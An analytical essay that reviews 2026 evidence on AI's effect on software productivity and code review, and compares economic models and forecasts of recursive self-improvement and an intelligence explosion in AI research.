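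Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise occurred across the whole company at once, so the researchers prefer a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times for the effect of AI. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools and rose further as they gained experience, although high output may also partly cause heavy use. The requests did not get smaller, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into more pieces to meet the target.

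Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap with automated review.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

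The volume of careful human review therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. If the company had kept requiring written comments on the same share of requests, and reviewers could not have done more, its total output could have grown only by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.1.

It is still unclear whether less review did any harm. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, but that measure would not capture slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other requests by the same developer, after adjusting for size. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

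*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, pull requests made with AI closed faster than those made by people alone. Some of that speed comes from skipping review, since 79% of the merged AI pull requests had received no review or comment from anyone else.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain through to published software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

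| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, as Jones does for whole economies. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. At an elasticity of 0.25, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 26% rise in a product's output when the tasks that make up half its cost can be done in unlimited quantity.

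Releases are a crude measure, though. A team that publishes a new version every month will show no increase, even if each version contains much more than the last. Bun 1.4 counts as one release, although it includes a complete rewrite and fixes for more than 2,900 reported problems. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at app use. They found no increase in total use, even though developers have published more new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people have not found them yet. The data do not show which explanation is right.

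### Cheap checks and costly ones

The GDPval arithmetic helps explain why the Bun port went so much faster than ordinary development. When a model's own working time is negligible, repeated attempts with a check after each give a speedup of roughly

*w* × *H* / *R*,

where *w* is the share of attempts that pass, *H* is the time a person would need for the task and *R* is the time a person needs to check it. In GDPval, checking took more than a quarter of the time of doing the work, so no model could have been more than 3.7 times faster under that arrangement. In the Bun port, a computer ran most of the checks, and Sumner's own checking time was small compared with three years of engineering.

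Large gains are therefore most likely where a machine can check the result and the work divides into many independent pieces. Translating a well-tested program and fixing thousands of compiler errors both meet these conditions. Gains are smaller where the requirements exist mainly in people's heads, which would explain why experts slowed down on projects they knew well in METR's first trial. He et al. found a similar difference within one company, where adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

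Most of this evidence comes from software, where work is unusually easy to check, so it doesn't justify expecting a gain like Bun's in medicine. The GDPval figures cover more occupations, but they come from separate timings of models and people, and nobody timed a whole office before and after it adopted AI.

Long tasks are also delayed because agents often need human help to finish them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier examined tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures are self-reported and exclude failed tasks.

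Waiting for a person to intervene can delay an agent far longer than the person takes to type. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes for a task that takes a person six hours, which makes it 12 times faster. If it gets stuck halfway while its supervisor is in a two-hour meeting, the task takes two and a half hours, and the agent is only 2.4 times faster. Not getting stuck would save two hours, whereas doubling the agent's writing speed would save 15 minutes.

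## What the two advantages do to forecasts of technological change

Forecasters care more about the speed of AI research than about the speed of any other work. Faster research produces the next AI system sooner, and that system may then do part of the research for its successor. This loop is often called recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research without people. Forecasters disagree mainly about how strong the loop will be.

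### A growth equation for AI research

Many forecasts start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research effort produces new technology. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

*A* is software efficiency, meaning how much a system achieves with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is the rate at which that efficiency improves. *L* is research labour and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as a field matures.

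Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as efficiency rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. With λ = 0.6, a company would need 78% more researchers after every doubling to keep its growth rate steady.

Once AI systems can do the research, *L* depends on how many of them a company can run. That number is proportional to its computation *C* and to how efficiently its software uses it, so L = C × A. The equation becomes

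dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and the growth rate is δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With a fixed amount of computation, growth speeds up as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table takes β = 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | +7% | −7% |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
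| Time for unlimited doublings | 14.9 years | never |

At a constant growth rate, ten doublings would take ten years. The two cases therefore look much alike for several years, although in one of them efficiency eventually becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite efficiency. The equation would stop describing reality before then, but it might fit well over a large range of capability.

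Copying enters the model through L = C × A. A better method doesn't give a human laboratory more staff, but a laboratory staffed by AI systems can use it to run more copies on the same chips, and the copies don't need to be taught. Improvements in *A* can accumulate even if models inherit nothing from earlier ones, because people also pass on methods by publishing them. Ord adds that the equation describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since a higher *A* gives the company more researchers without making any of them cleverer.

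Papers on this subject use *r* for the returns to research but define it differently. Ord writes r = 1 + λ − β. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write r = λα/β, where α is the weight of labour, rather than computation for experiments, in research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 under either definition, but the values are not interchangeable. With λ = 0.3, β = 0.1 and α = 1, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's is 3.

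### Speed counts for more than copies

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a company that runs 330,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. The copies would equal 18.8 million human researchers (330,000 × 57) only if they never duplicated one another's work. If their total output instead grows with the number of copies raised to the power of 0.4, an illustrative figure, 330,000 copies contribute as much as 161 with no overlap, and multiplying by 57 for their speed gives the equivalent of about 9,200 human researchers.

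If 18.8 million is used as *L* in the growth equation, with λ = 0.4, L^λ is only about 810, because the exponent shrinks the speed along with the number of copies. But a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate her own work, since what she does in the afternoon builds on what she did in the morning. A model with a single number for labour underestimates the contribution of these fast copies by a factor of 11. It should apply the exponent only to the number of copies, then multiply the result by their speed.

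Human teams also duplicate work. At the same power of 0.4, a team of 1,000 people has the effective output of about 16, so the AI workforce would put in about 580 times the team's effort, compared with 18,800 times if no work were duplicated. Neither figure allows for time spent waiting for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden assume a smaller workforce. They imagine AI replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would equal 900 researchers for every person if the copies' work added up fully. Yet their median estimate is that software would at first improve only eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a range from 2 to 32. They based this estimate on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things the systems could do, and a simple formula. Raising 900 to a power of about 0.3 gives the same eightfold figure.

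Later improvements may increase the number of copies far more than their speed. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software) might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each much more capable but thinking only four times as fast. Raising the 1,000-fold increase in copies to the illustrative power of 0.4 gives a factor of about 16. Multiplied by the fourfold gain in speed, this would raise research effort about 63-fold, before counting the gain in capability.

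### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time needed for one round of this loop the "generation time".

Suppose capability doubles in each round. If the rounds take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, shrinking as in Sotala's speed explosion, they total less than 12 months, so capability would pass every finite level within a year. If every round takes six months instead, capability grows exponentially, doubling twice a year for as long as the process continues.

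Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes the same amount of time and adds a finite amount, capability cannot reach infinity by a particular date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into the time. This holds even if each system squares the capability of the last, going from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. But if the rounds shrink fast enough, even small gains can take capability to infinity by a particular date, as long as they add up without limit.

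The table gives the months needed for 5, 10 and 20 doublings on four schedules. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, and 20 by about a million.

| Length of successive rounds, in months | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every time | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 … | 13.7 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| 6, 3, 1.5, then 1 every time | 12.5 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
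| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 … | 11.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Only the last schedule reaches infinity by a fixed date, and nobody could keep to it, because the twentieth round would take 30 seconds. The rounds in the second schedule also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total length grows without limit.

Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some point. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The quick changes affect too little of the system to sustain progress on their own. He finds it plausible that growth would start exponential at human speed, become faster than exponential while the generations got shorter, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off.

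Early measurements of accelerating progress are hard to interpret. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for infinity. Ord points out that the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. He also warns against taking comfort from this, because even without an explosion, AI research at a steady ten times its normal speed would fit a decade of progress into each year.

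*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows another idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, is above 1, and its generation time determines whether it spreads over days or months. The paper defines a similar number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements build on one another from cycle to cycle. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up, and a company that had not passed it could still progress rapidly for other reasons.

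### What faster thinking can shorten

Faster thinking shortens only part of a round. The table breaks down a hypothetical six-month round and adds three changes one after another. First, the AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Second, the developer starts training from the previous model's weights, which cuts the training run by two thirds. Third, better planning halves the number of experiments.

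| Stage (months) | Before | Faster thinking | Old weights as well | Fewer experiments as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and coding | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Experiments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Final training run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Testing and review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Thinking 50 times faster makes the round only 1.5 times faster, and thinking a thousand times faster would save barely another day. The inherited weights save another month here but would save less in a long training run, because the advantage of a reused model fades as new training continues.

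More efficient software can also shorten the training run. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but not both. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use some of their progress to shorten training runs, and the main conclusions held.

Experiments are harder to shorten. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers who think at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Better chips take longer still. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, improving software has the shortest delays, since it requires only training new models, and chip production has the longest, since it requires new factories. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it also published Davidson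 and Houlden's paper.)

### Whether thinking can replace computation

If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, its progress would depend on how well thinking can substitute for computation. Experiments already use most of the computation in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

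Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and computation combine as

R = L^α × C^(1−α),

where *R* is research effort and *C* here is computation for experiments. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, on the same scale that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the economy. With α = 0.5, a thousand times as much labour gives 32 times as much research effort. If the elasticity were 0.5 and both inputs had equal weight, the same increase in labour would not quite double research effort, and no further increase could take it past double. Much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion therefore comes down to a number that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, was inconclusive.

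A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, try ideas on small models first and find a bug before it ruins an expensive run. But some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and researchers can discover this only by running a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithms have improved while computation was growing, so nobody knows how well researchers would do without that growth.

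AI systems that do research also need chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very low, but growth at that rate would soon force the company to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

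The best way to test whether thinking can substitute for experiments would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computation, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, thinking is a poor substitute for experiments.

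The amount of computation can also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the software loop because someone has to make and install the chips.

### Four forecasts and their assumptions

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the boldest of four well-known forecasts, arguing that technological change in general will outpace human institutions. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, the paper's conservative estimate is that total research capability, human and AI combined, will grow about fivefold a year, or 10 million-fold in a decade, which is enough for over 300 years of technological progress at current rates.

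This estimate already assumes steeply diminishing returns to research effort. If progress were proportional to research capability, fivefold annual growth would produce about six million years' worth of progress in the decade. Making progress proportional to capability raised to a power of about 0.3 reduces the total to 300 years. But achieving even 300 years of technological progress in ten would require factories, clinical trials and regulators to speed up as well.

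Davidson and Houlden forecast only AI progress. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI will compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. Their model holds computation fixed and attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. The initial eightfold speedup alone would produce eight years of software progress in a year, which equals four years of total progress. Their 60% estimate therefore depends mostly on that initial speedup and on progress not slowing soon afterwards, while the feedback loop matters much more for the ten-year forecast.

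AI 2027 forecasts faster progress. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert its median forecast to six years of progress in the eight months after AI becomes a superhuman coder, and ten years in 13 months, which is about nine times the recent pace. They put the chance of an even faster explosion at around 20%. They also cite the sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that software alone could sustain such an explosion beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

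Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold each year. They multiply annual growth in computation per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get about 11, then round down. At that rate, a company that can run one copy of an AI system today could run 10 billion in ten years, more than the world's population. The researchers think capability might grow exponentially as a result, only linearly, or anywhere in between, and they don't commit to a date or a speedup.

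| Forecast | Speed and copies | Main limits in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | One measure of research capability, growing 5-fold a year | Diminishing returns to research | Over 300 years of technology in a decade |
| Davidson and Houlden | 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed | Fixed computation, ideas harder to find, a ceiling on software | About 60% chance of over 3 years of AI progress in one |
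| AI 2027 | 330,000 copies at 57 times human speed | Time that people would need to reach each milestone without AI | About 10 years of AI progress in 13 months |
| Genewein and colleagues | Effective computation growing 10-fold a year | Data, resources, harder research, evaluation, deliberate slowdown and others | No single forecast |

Genewein and colleagues use their growth rate of tenfold a year to argue that harder research may be only a minor obstacle. Economists have estimated that keeping chips improving at their usual pace takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but at the tenfold rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, and that the extra researchers would still need experiments.

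Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. A few months of review between systems would greatly change a forecast like theirs. If each round took two months and review added two more, progress would be half as fast.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now report heavy use of AI in their own research. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of Claude Code, and that each person's code output has risen eightfold. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from close to $0 a day in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff gained access to GPT-6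 Astra.

None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, 17 times as much code led to only 1.3 times as many releases, and spending on AI measures cost rather than progress. Researchers' own estimates come closer to measuring the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers, and roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates may be too high, because developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

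Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to work out whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers.

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
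2. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. The third number is how much research productivity rises, in per cent, with each additional point on the index.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. The first two multiply to 0.065, so the third must exceed about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported gains among AI engineers that it has been about 9% since coding agents came out. That makes the product about 0.6, so the loop cannot yet sustain acceleration by itself, though they see signs that it is getting stronger.

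A loop of this strength could still have a large effect. In the same model, if research inputs kept growing at their usual rate, a strength of 0.6 would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.4 times as fast as without the loop. That growth would slow again if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement a year, but the highest estimate they cite is tenfold. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The 9% could also be too high. If engineers who report a fourfold gain are only twice as productive, it should be about half as high. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out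 a substantial acceleration.

The index could reveal an acceleration if it rose much faster than current trends imply, for long enough to rule out a single unusually good model as the cause. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together imply a gain of about 17 points a year even if the loop does not strengthen.

A burst of fast progress could also end quickly. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only by about half, according to Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. For instance, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible speed can only get twice as fast.

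Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit, the easiest improvements. If so, the first large gains are weak evidence of how quickly agents will make the harder ones.

Fast progress in AI research might also not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Because improvements to algorithms are easy to check, AI research could accelerate for a time while most other jobs changed little.

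### The frontier and ordinary use

A forecast of technological change has to predict how AI will be deployed as well as what the best AI can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, distinguishes between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions, so much of the 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions.

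A simple trajectory can separate the two. Suppose each new AI system improves on the last by an amount that takes six months today. The first round takes six months, the second four and the third three. Every later round takes two months, which is the time that remained in the earlier example once thinking was almost instant.

For adoption, suppose that a quarter of businesses use AI at the start and that the ratio of users to non-users keeps growing by 66% a year, as in the S-curve fitted earlier. Suppose also that each business needs two years after first using AI to reorganize its work around it. All of these assumptions are illustrative.

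| Years from the start | Frontier (years of progress at today's pace) | Businesses using AI | Businesses reorganized around AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 48% | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 60% | 36% |

An observer who counted completed systems after a year would find no acceleration, because two rounds fit into the first 12 months, as before. Six rounds fit into each of the next two years. After three years, the frontier has advanced as far as it would have in seven at the earlier pace, but almost two thirds of businesses still work much as they did before AI.

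Frontier progress and adoption respond to different changes. If large experiments and safety tests kept each round at four months or longer, the frontier would advance by only four years' worth of progress in the three years, and the adoption columns would stay the same. If more capable AI were instead easier to adopt, so that adoption moved along its curve twice as fast and firms needed only one year to reorganize, 72% of businesses would have reorganized by the third year.
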